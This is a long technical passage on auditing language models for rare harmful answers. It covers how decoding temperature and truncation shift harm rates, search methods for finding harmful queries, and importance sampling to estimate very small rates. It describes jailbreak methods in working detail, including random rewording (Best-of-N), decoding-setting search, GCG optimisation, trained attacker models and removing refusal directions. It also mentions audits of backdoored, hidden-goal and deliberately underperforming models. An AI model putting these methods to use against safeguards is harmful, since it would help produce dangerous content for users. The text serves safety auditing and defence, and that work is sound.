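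It is tempting to test at temperature 2, where rare harm is cheap to find, and convert the result to the deployed temperature. That works for a single token whose probabilities are known. A whole answer contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratios, so the share of harmful answers at one temperature doesn't determine the share at another. (Reweighting each answer by its probability under both settings can bridge the gap, as the section on estimating very small rates explains.)

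With a vocabulary of realistic size, the probability of a harmful response can peak at an intermediate temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the first token has a 99.8% chance of starting a refusal and a 0.1% chance of starting a harmful response, with the last 0.1% split equally among 50,000 nonsense tokens. The chance of a harmful start rises to 0.73% at temperature 1.5, then falls to 0.39% at temperature 2, where 87% of draws are nonsense. An auditor who tested only temperatures 1 and 2 would miss the worst setting.

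### Truncation and exact zeros

Softmax alone never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. This matters in long answers: *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a 3% chance per token of drawing something implausible makes at least one such token almost certain over 500 tokens. Operators therefore usually combine temperature with truncation, most commonly top-k or top-p. Another form, min-p, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, as *p-less Sampling* (2025) explains. In each case, according to *DoubtLess* (2026), the program sets the discarded tokens' scores to minus infinity, so their probabilities become exactly zero and those of the remaining tokens sum to one.

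Truncation can make harmful output more or less likely. In the example with 50,000 nonsense tokens, a top-k of 20 at temperature 2 removes nearly all the nonsense and raises the probability of the harmful opening from 0.39% to 3.1%. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) also ran into nonsense in practice. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They had to switch to a different truncation method to study the model's refusals at those temperatures.

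The order in which a program applies temperature and truncation also matters, because the same settings can give different failure rates in different programs. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, truncates first by default, while the transformers library applies temperature first. For example, a model might assign 94% probability to a refusal and 6% to a harmful opening, with temperature set to 0.7 and top-p to 0.95. If truncation comes first, both tokens survive because the refusal alone doesn't reach 95%, and temperature then lowers the harmful opening to 1.9%. If temperature comes first, it raises the refusal to 98%, which satisfies top-p by itself, so the harmful opening is never sampled.

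After n clean answers, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a harmful answer is about 3/n, even if the decoding settings discard unlikely tokens. A harmful answer that needs even one discarded token can't occur under those settings, and an auditor with access to the probabilities can prove this for a particular answer by checking its tokens in turn. But there are too many harmful answers to check them all, and the same harmful content may be worded using only common tokens.

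That bound also holds only at the tested truncation setting. With top-p at 0.95, the discarded tokens can hold up to 5% of the probability at each step. If every harmful answer began with one of them, a test with truncation would never produce a harmful answer, but the same model without truncation could give one to one request in twenty. Testing without truncation can also underestimate the risk from a model deployed with top-p at 0.95. Truncation can multiply the probability of each surviving token by up to 1/0.95, so a harmful answer made of 100 tokens that all survive truncation could be up to 169 times as likely in deployment as in the test.

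### How much the settings change in real models

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues got safety-trained open models to answer unsafe requests. Angell and colleagues summarise the method as "simply searching over the hyperparameters used for decoding". The attack needs no special wording and no access to the weights beyond running the model, so an attacker can search over any setting that a user can change.

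The comparison by Angell and colleagues described earlier raised both the temperature, from 0 to 1.0, and the number of answers, from 1 to 10,000. It shows that one greedy answer is a poor guide to what sampling can produce, but it can't separate the effect of temperature from that of sampling more answers.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature and truncation switched off. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request "flips" if its five answers at one temperature don't all get the same label.

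| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Some of the flips at temperature 0 come from tiny numerical differences between runs, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling. These differences can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens and so change all the text that follows. (A later section explains where the differences arise.) Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama.

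The judge accounts for other flips. Qwen 2.5's five texts were identical on 154 requests, but the judge gave them different labels on 9 of those requests. It ran at its provider's default temperature, so its answers were sampled too. Those 9 are a minimum, because Larsen could only isolate the judge's inconsistency where the texts matched exactly. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would have produced about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the judge's inconsistency affects the temperature 0 figures more than it first appears.

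The flip rates aren't harm rates either, because many flips are between a refusal and partial help. An average of 24.9% of requests flipped across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. The instability was also concentrated in requests whose harm is debatable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

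In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that the higher temperature may have made the text too incoherent to be useful. In Broadwater's calibration test, which used 100 answers per prompt at each temperature, the failure rate instead rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The two studies used different models, prompts and definitions of failure, and Broadwater's definition may count some of the incoherent answers that Larsen's excludes. An auditor therefore can't assume that a higher temperature will either raise or lower the mean harm rate.

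Larsen recommends sampling one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers are meant to find the label that most answers to a request would get. They don't suit an audit for rare harm, because a request that gets a harmful answer 1 time in 100 would still have "refusal" as its most common label at any sample size an auditor is likely to use.

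### When refusals give way

To study refusals, Howard and colleagues gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to refuse, and recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten answers to every prompt at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and three judge models voted on each answer. The table gives the share of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

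| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

The number of answers stays at ten here, so the effect of temperature is clear. Llama's rate is the lowest at temperature 1.0 but roughly quintuples by 2.0, so the ranking of models depends on temperature as well as on sample size. Some of these lapses are harmless, because models also refuse innocent prompts, and answering one of those is an improvement.

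Their remedy is to start each answer with greedy decoding. If the opening matches a known refusal, the program completes the refusal greedily and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples an answer as usual. At temperature 2, this raised the average share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model doesn't refuse. The method fails mainly when a refusal opens with unfamiliar wording, and it can't help with harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

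Howard and colleagues also checked the prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the sampled answers to these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. A rate of 1% is high for an audit, at a thousand times the medical line's limit of 1 in 100,000, although they describe the risk as low. The true figure could be lower, because a judging panel that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a hundred would produce about the same result. It could also be higher, because they stopped every answer at 128 tokens and would have missed any harm that came later. Ordinary medical questions would presumably lead to fewer harmful answers than prompts from safety benchmarks, but a harmless greedy answer is not enough evidence to drop a query from a sampled test.

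### The case against deterministic testing

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference is misleading in general. On safety, they claim that deterministic runs systematically underestimate the risk of rare dangerous answers, and that determinism makes an exploit reliably repeatable once someone has found it.

The evidence above supports Joshi and colleagues' first claim for a service that samples, but not for one that really is deterministic. A deterministic service never shows users an answer off the greedy path, so it is correct to leave such answers out of the estimate. Joshi and colleagues are right that paraphrases can expose failures that a single standard wording hides, but that is a reason to test more queries under either kind of decoding.

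Their second claim is true, but sampling offers little protection against someone who can ask again. Larsen looked at 454 request-model pairs that had produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 attempts. The median number of attempts needed to get one was two. Repeatability also helps the defender, who can reproduce a reported failure, block it and check that the block works.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, where the same request always returns exactly the same text, from distributional reproducibility, where individual answers vary but harmful ones keep appearing at the same rate across seeds, machines and server loads. A certificate for a sampled service needs only the second, weaker property. An auditor can check it by splitting the test between machines and times of day and comparing the failure rates, although with few or no failures the comparison will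 reveal only large differences.

### Running the test

The main test should use the live service's settings, copied from its serving configuration, because defaults vary too much between models to guess. Howard and colleagues list top-p 0.8, top-k 20 and a penalty on repeated words for Qwen2.5, but top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 for the Gemma models. Temperature 1.0 with no truncation, as in Larsen's highest-temperature condition, matches neither. The test record should include every penalty, the maximum answer length, the version of the program that runs the model, and the order in which that program applies temperature and truncation.

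*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators document and justify their sampling settings and record how the provider serves the model. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), deals mainly with capability tests, in which an evaluator may tune the settings to get the model's best performance. A harm auditor needs the same records but has less freedom to choose settings, because the audit has to measure the service that people will actually use.

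If users can change a setting, the auditor has to test the values available to them and report each result separately. Suppose the medical line offers four modes with different temperatures. If three never produce a dangerous dose and the fourth does so 4 times in 100,000, the average across the modes is 1 in 100,000, but users of the fourth mode face four times that rate.

The amount of testing depends on what the operator wants to certify. If the service will launch only when all four modes pass, 300,000 clean answers for each are enough at 95% confidence, since any bad mode has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the operator plans to keep whichever modes pass, and all four are bad, the probability of wrongly approving at least one could reach 18.5%. Dividing the 5% error equally among the modes keeps that probability at or below 5%, but raises the requirement to about 438,000 clean answers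 for each.

A temperature slider from 0 to 2 has too many positions to test them all. Testing only its ends isn't enough, as the example with 50,000 nonsense tokens showed. With top-p, a harmful token can go from impossible to possible at a single threshold. It is usually better for the operator to offer a few fixed values, or no choice at all. Each extra mode requires at least another 5,000 hours of judging by the medical line's pharmacists.

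Some providers hide their settings or ignore the ones a customer sends. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, says that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An auditor who ran a temperature sweep there without reading the documentation would just be repeating the same test. A simple check is to ask a question with several plausible answers a few hundred times at each setting and see whether the mix of answers changes.

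Outsiders can sometimes work out hidden decoding settings. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) distinguishes top-k from top-p using prompts that have many almost equally likely answers, so missing answers reveal a cut-off. Outsiders can calculate the temperature with the ratio rule given at the start of this section. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 but appear 94% and 6% of the time, the ratio has gone from 4 to about 16, so the temperature is about 0.5. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) proves that this approach also works when the service uses top-k or top-p, since truncation leaves the ratio between the remaining tokens unchanged. The calculation requires knowing the probabilities at temperature 1, which a closed provider may not reveal.

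If the provider hides the settings, the auditor should test through the same interface, account type and system instructions as the users, and limit the claim to the service as the provider ran it between stated dates. The provider can change a hidden setting without notice, so the auditor also needs a way to detect changes, for example by repeating a few harmless questions every day and tracking how often each answer appears. In the example above, a move from temperature 1 to 0.5 would cut the less common answer from about 20 in 100 to about 6, which a hundred repeats would usually reveal. After a clear shift, the auditor has to test again before renewing the claim, because the earlier clean answers came from a different distribution.

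## Searching for rare harmful behaviour

A random test draws each question about as often as users ask it, so it seldom includes one that almost nobody asks. Suppose one question in a million to the medical line uses a wording that leads the model to recommend a dangerous dose half the time. A test of 300,000 answers has about a 14% chance of catching at least one of these recommendations. A search looks for the questions most likely to produce harmful answers, however rarely users ask them.

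A single confirmed dangerous answer proves that the model can give it under the tested settings, and it shows the operator what to repair. It can't show how often the model gives dangerous answers in ordinary use, because the auditor, like the red team discussed earlier, didn't choose the question at random. The auditor therefore leaves such cases out of the count used to estimate that rate, and should finish the search before starting the count, because any repair means counting again.

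An auditor can look for a query that is more likely to produce a harmful answer, sample more answers to the same query, or alter the model so that harmful answers become more common. An auditor who alters the model then has to check that the deployed version can give the same answers.

### Rewording the request and asking again

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) combined new wordings with repeated sampling. Their program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, draws one answer, and tries again with new changes until it gets a harmful answer or reaches a limit. They ran it on 159 HarmBench requests at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With altered wordings, it gave at least one harmful answer to 41% of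 the requests within 100 attempts and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o did so for 89% within 10,000 attempts. People reviewed every answer that the judge model flagged, so the judge's false alarms account for little of these success rates, although the reviewers counted partial information as a success.

Repeating the original wording worked less well. With 500 attempts per request, the altered wordings succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. (Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the growth in success, which *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes; the section on forecasting takes this up.)

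Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the success rate after 10,000 attempts by only 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, so greedy decoding is a weak defence against someone who can reword a request thousands of times. It does stop plain repetition, because 10,000 identical requests to a fully deterministic service amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either in the query or through randomness in the target.

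A wording that produced a harmful answer once often did not do so when it was sent again. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text prompts another 100 times each at temperature 1, about 30% of the answers were harmful on average. This is expected from a search that stops at its first success. Even if all the wordings were equally unlikely to cause harm, like the queries in deployment A, the search could still find one that succeeded by chance. To estimate a found query's harm probability, the auditor has to draw new answers to it and exclude the one that led to its discovery.

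### Dividing the budget between wording and sampling

Many attacks make directed changes to the query instead of random ones. A program edits the query step by step to make a compliant answer more likely, then typically draws a single greedy answer at the end. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is a good use of computation. One step of GCG, a widely used attack of this kind, takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers. For the four other attacks they studied, the equivalent is between 35 and 392 answers.

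They ran all five attacks against four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the query after every step and sampled many answers to each saved query at temperature 0.7, so they could work out afterwards what any split of the computing between steps and answers would have achieved. With the same amount of computing, drawing more answers raised the share of requests with a harmful answer by up to 37 percentage points. It could also match the standard attack's result with about a hundredth of the computing. Matching it took the least computing with 100 to 200 answers, or close to 500, the most they tried, for more severe harm. Whether they drew the answers at the end or spread them over the steps made little difference.

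The table gives the share of requests for which GCG obtained a harmful answer after 250 steps.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, with extra safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, with the "circuit breakers" defence | 2% | 11% |

The ranking again changes with how many answers the auditor draws. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 after one answer but less safe after 50. An auditor who drew one answer would also have judged the two defended models about equally safe.

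Beyer and colleagues then looked at how the attacks work. The judge's scores fell into rough clusters: refusals, answers that complied but were useless, and answers that were harmful. GCG reduced the refusals, but the compliant answers were about as harmful at the end of the attack as at the start. The harm probability of a query is a product,

p(x) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful, given no refusal),

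and the optimisation raised only the first factor. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time and a fifth of its other answers are harmful, so that p(x) is 1 in 5,000. An attack that removed every refusal would raise p(x) to 20%, and one answer would still miss the harm four times in five. Fourteen answers would find it with 95% probability.

Of the attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR (in which one language model rewrites the query for another) consistently produced queries that worked better than the first one they tried.

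In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 1,000 answers to each unaltered request produced a harmful answer for 65% of requests. Five steps of a modified GCG followed by 50 answers reached 64%, using about as much compute as sampling 510 answers. With 250 steps, the same method reached 84%, but used about as much compute as sampling 23,000 answers. A few steps therefore seem worthwhile, while hundreds make sense mainly for requests where every method that uses less compute has failed. This could change for larger models or for services that truncate unlikely tokens, neither of which the study covered.

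### Training a model to write the queries

A query that an optimiser has built token by token may not resemble anything a patient would type. To find ordinary-looking queries, researchers train a language model, called an investigator, to write queries that trigger a stated behaviour in a target model. A judge scores each of the target's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the investigator more likely to write queries whose answers score well. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) reports that such investigators outperformed earlier attacks and could also search for hallucinations and other odd behaviour.

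Rare behaviour makes this training difficult. If the target refuses nearly every query, nearly every score is zero, and the investigator can't tell which of its failures came close. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a remedy from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. It draws answers from a proposal model, an altered model that shows the behaviour readily, and then calculates how likely the real target was to give those answers. This yields a lower limit on the harm probability called the propensity bound. In its simplest form, where the proposal model Q gives only harmful answers y and M is the target,

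log p(x) ≥ average over answers from Q of [log M(y|x) − log Q(y|x)].

If a new query raises the target's harm probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million, ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers before or after the change. The bound can still show the increase, which makes it useful for guiding a search. It is a poor estimate of the harm rate, though, because it can be far below the true value. Suppose Q gives two harmful answers equally often, and the target gives them with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹². The target's harm probability is then at least 10⁻⁴, but the bound is only 2 × 10⁻⁸, because averaging logarithms gives so much weight to the very unlikely answer.

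Transluce used the bound in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) to search Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the investigators found previously unknown behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm in response to messages that seemed ordinary.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares training an investigator with the bound to two other methods. One trains the investigator directly against the target. The other, a curriculum, starts with a version of the target whose refusals have been weakened and restores them in stages as the investigator improves. The behaviours were instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. Each query got one answer, which counted as a success if it met every point of a strict rubric.

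They first trained a separate investigator for each behaviour, using only behaviours that had never appeared in thousands of attempts on the real target. Across 12 combinations of behaviour and target, direct training and the propensity bound each succeeded in one. The curriculum succeeded in all 12, with average success rates from under 1% to 61%. They then trained each investigator on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others, and the methods ranked differently.

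| Training method | Success on new behaviours, Gemma 4 31B | Success on new behaviours, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

This is probably because the easier behaviours in a mixed set teach the investigator skills it needs for the harder ones. No method was best in every case, so an auditor who relies on only one will sometimes miss behaviour that another would have found easily.

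Transluce has since applied automated search more broadly in *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. The patterns range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. After finding a pattern, the researchers sampled many new answers to estimate how often it occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers, while others appeared consistently.

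Their searches also exploited gaps in the judge's rubric. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm, and the search found such advice. People had to read each search's results and correct the rubric over several rounds. Random sampling would produce such misjudged outputs only occasionally, but a search is rewarded for finding them, so a judge that is accurate enough to measure how often a behaviour occurs may still be too unreliable to guide a search.

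### Amplifying what training changed

An auditor with access to two versions of a model can search without changing the query at all. Aranguri and McGrath describe the method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each token, the program takes the scores from the model before and after a stage of training and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = after + α × (after − before).

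Suppose training has raised the probability of a harmful opening from 0.001% to 0.1%, and a refusal is the only alternative. With α at 1, the amplified probability is about 9%.

The first test used a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When the model was asked an unrelated question about a marriage, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. In a second test, the model had a backdoor, a planted behaviour that should appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in 1 answer in 5,000. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50, and the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to use it.

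When safety training has suppressed a behaviour, the auditor can also amplify in the other direction, pushing the model's scores back towards those of the earlier version and beyond them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this as a first step towards estimating how often the behaviour occurs, which the next section covers.

A harmful answer from an amplified model doesn't prove that the deployed model has a problem. In Aranguri and McGrath's third test, a small OLMo model that had completed 5% of a training stage refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary answers, which puts its compliance rate below about 1 in 17,000. The amplified version complied 1 time in 25. By the end of the stage, the ordinary model complied 1 time in 100, so the amplification had given a useful early warning about a model that did not yet exist. Goodfire presents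 the method as a way to detect a behaviour, one that would overestimate how common the behaviour is. Before reporting an amplified answer as a finding, the auditor should calculate its probability under the deployed model or get a similar answer from that model by ordinary sampling.

Testers can steer a model towards a behaviour while keeping its answers close to what it would normally write. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) compared six methods using equal amounts of compute and found steering the model's answers more promising than altering its inputs. The paper's own method does both, and the answers it finds are no less probable under the model than those from ordinary testing. It brought out more of the unwanted behaviour in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Ordinary testing eventually caught up, but needed many more samples. All these methods require the model's token scores, which outside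 auditors of a closed service may not have.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts this in a formula. Let q₁ be the chance that the search reports the behaviour in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it reports it in a model that doesn't. After n independent searches that find nothing, the odds that the model has the behaviour are the earlier odds multiplied by

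[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

To estimate q₁, an auditor needs a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the positive control was a model trained to have a hidden goal. An AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools identified the goal in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The table assumes that the auditor initially gives the behaviour a 50% chance of being present and that the search never raises a false alarm.

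| Search | Chance of finding the behaviour if present | Belief that it is present after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 13% | 47% |
| Many agents, pooled | 42% | 37% |
| A hypothetical stronger search | 95% | 5% |

If ten single-agent runs all found nothing, the belief would fall to 20%, provided the runs were independent. They probably aren't independent, because the agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and agents that start with the same wrong idea will miss the same things. False alarms also weaken the evidence. If the stronger search also flagged 90% of safe models, finding nothing would lower the belief only to 33%.

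Testing a search on positive controls, which are models with a planted behaviour, can make the search look more effective than it is. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports the argument that models fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour are unrealistically easy to detect. But even planted behaviour can be hard to find. In one auditing competition that the paper describes, auditors trying to identify models that deliberately underperformed classified one model in five correctly.

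An empty search may also reflect a fault in the search. In the experiments by Burzyński and colleagues, some investigators trained with the propensity bound failed because they kept refusing to write the queries, which says nothing about the target. *GreyZone* (2026) makes the same point about agents: a timeout or a failed delivery doesn't show that the agent resisted an attack. Such runs belong in a separate column of the report. (It also warns against the opposite error, since an agent's statement that it has leaked private data does not prove a leak.)

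The number of attempts alone is a poor measure of effort. Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 after combining their method with another attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a red team's findings can also depend on its composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. A report of a search that found nothing should therefore give the methods, the auditor's access, the number of distinct queries, the number of answers to each, the amount of computing used, the judge, the decoding settings and the result on a positive control. It should also list what the search did not cover. *WeirdChat*, for instance, covers only behaviour that a single message can trigger, so it would miss a harm that builds up over ten turns.

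With those details, a search that finds nothing can support a claim such as "this method finds the behaviour in nine out of ten comparable models that have it, and did not find it here". It can't establish how often harm occurs in ordinary traffic, or that a better search would also fail. In the experiment by Burzyński and colleagues, one investigator's thousands of failed attempts correctly showed that it rarely succeeded, but a better-trained investigator then succeeded on up to 61% of its attempts.

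Search can also mislead by turning up cases too rare to matter. If one user in 10 million would send a query that gets a harmful answer 50% of the time, that query produces one harmful answer per 20 million responses. The medical line would give such an answer about once a century, while a service with 2.5 billion messages a day would give 125 a day. Schwettmann notes that investigators learn which situations trigger a behaviour but not how likely those situations are in real use, and suggests measuring on real user data where it is available.

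User data may not be enough to decide this, though. Suppose a search finds a type of question to which the medical line gives a dangerous dose 30% of the time, and none of the 50,000 logged questions resembles it. The logs rule out only shares of traffic above about 1 in 17,000, as calculated earlier, so such questions alone could still cause a harm rate of about 1 in 56,000, nearly twice the limit of 1 in 100,000. The auditor therefore can't use the logs to dismiss the finding as too rare.

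## Estimating and bounding rates too small to count

If the medical line gives a dangerous answer to one particular question one time in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who has the model's weights can sometimes estimate the rate from a few hundred answers.

### Reweighting answers from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws answers from a proposal model, which gives harmful answers often, and then corrects for the difference. Let M(y|x) be the probability that the target model gives answer y to query x, and Q(y|x) the probability that the proposal model does. The judge's label h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The harm probability p(x) is the total probability of all harmful answers, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q leaves it unchanged:

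p(x) = Σ M(y|x) h(y) = Σ Q(y|x) × [M(y|x) / Q(y|x)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from Q, in which each harmful answer counts by its weight w(y) = M(y|x)/Q(y|x). The auditor therefore draws N answers from the proposal model and calculates

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

Suppose the target produces a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the proposal does so with probability 1 in 5. The mean weight of the harmful draws is then 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 draws from the proposal, the auditor finds about 100 harmful answers, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which is 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would average 0.05 harmful answers in 500 draws, so it would nearly always find none. If all the harmful answers had the same weight, the standard error of the estimate would be about 9% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million draws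 for the same precision.

The propensity bound from the previous section averages the logarithms of the same weights, so it can fall far below the true rate. In that section's example, the two harmful answers have weights of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹². Their plain average is 10⁻⁴, the correct harm probability.

The proposal can also be the same model at a different temperature. In the earlier example, a harmful opening had a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 and 0.0001% at temperature 0.5. An auditor can estimate the rate at 0.5 by sampling at temperature 1 and counting each harmful opening as 0.001. If truncation in the test settings discards a token that the deployed settings keep, the estimate leaves out every harmful answer that uses it. A token discarded only by the deployed settings causes no such problem, because any answer containing it correctly gets a weight of zero.

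### How the estimate can go wrong

A few large weights can dominate the estimate. Suppose that 99 of every 100 harmful draws have a weight close to zero and the other has a weight of 0.05. The mean weight of the harmful draws is still 0.0005, but 500 draws now contain only about one harmful answer with the large weight. In 37% of audits they contain none, and the auditor reports a rate near zero.

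Long answers are especially prone to this, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token's ratio varies independently by about 10% between harmful answers, then over 200 tokens the standard error in the example rises from 9% to about 27% of the true rate. If each varies by 20%, the standard error is more than five times the true rate, and the estimate is useless. For models that reason before they answer, the weight has to include the reasoning tokens, which can number in the thousands.

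A proposal model that misses some kinds of harm causes an error that the auditor can't see. Suppose the medical line recommends overdoses with a probability of 1 in 20,000 and dangerous drug combinations with the same probability, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The proposal recommends an overdose in one draw in five but almost never a dangerous combination. In 500 draws, the auditor finds about 100 overdoses with a mean weight of 0.00025 and reports a rate of 1 in 20,000, half the true one. The apparent standard error is about 9% of the estimate, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 6 in 100,000 and excludes the true rate of 10 in 100,000.

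Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the proposal can give every harmful answer that the target can, but a single audit can still be far from the true rate. If the proposal recommends a dangerous combination one time in a million, such an answer has a weight of 50. About one audit in 2,000 will draw one and report a rate of about 10%. Nearly all the others will report half the true rate, even though the average over all the audits is correct.

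An importance-sampling estimate can't simply replace a clean count in a certificate. An answer's weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. If an auditor could show that no harmful answer has a weight above W, then N draws from the proposal with no harmful answers would support a 95% upper bound of about 3W/N, which is the rule of three when W equals 1. To do better than plain sampling, the auditor would have to show that the proposal makes every possible harmful answer more likely than the target does, including answers nobody has seen.

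### Building the proposal model

The best possible proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target gives them. Every weight would then equal the harm probability p(x), so one draw would give it exactly. Building this proposal would require already knowing the target's harmful answers, so Angell and colleagues approximate it in four steps.

They begin by steering, which means changing the model's internal activations while it writes. They run the target on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, average its activations over each set and take the difference between the averages. This gives a set of candidate "refusal directions", one for each layer and token position they consider. They keep one whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests while hardly affecting its replies to harmless ones. Steering then subtracts part of the activation h along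 that direction, r:

steered h = h − λ (r · h) r.

A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a λ of 1 removes the direction completely. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but the answers are less like the target's, so their weights vary more.

The second step, mixing, brings the proposal back towards the target. At each token, the program averages the two models' probabilities, giving the target a share α, so no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. The proposal can then give any answer the target can, but the weight of a whole answer can still be very large. With α at 0.5, the limit is 2 per token, or about 10³⁰ for a 100-token answer.

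Switching helps more with long answers. The proposal writes only the first few tokens, and the unaltered target writes the rest. Every later token has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. In the example where each ratio varies by 20%, altering only the first ten tokens would reduce the standard error to about 11%, if the proposal still gave harmful answers one time in five. Switching works well when the main obstacle to a harmful answer is an opening refusal. It helps less when the harm depends on a choice late in the answer, such as one wrong digit in a dose.

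Last, they choose λ, α and the switching point using a tenth of the queries, and keep the same settings for the rest. They draw answers from proposals with random settings, reweight the harmful ones to match the target, and pick the settings under which those answers are most likely. A kind of harm that never appears in these trial answers can't influence the choice.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests from their comparison of greedy and repeated sampling. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the proposal, and the estimates generally agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 draws.

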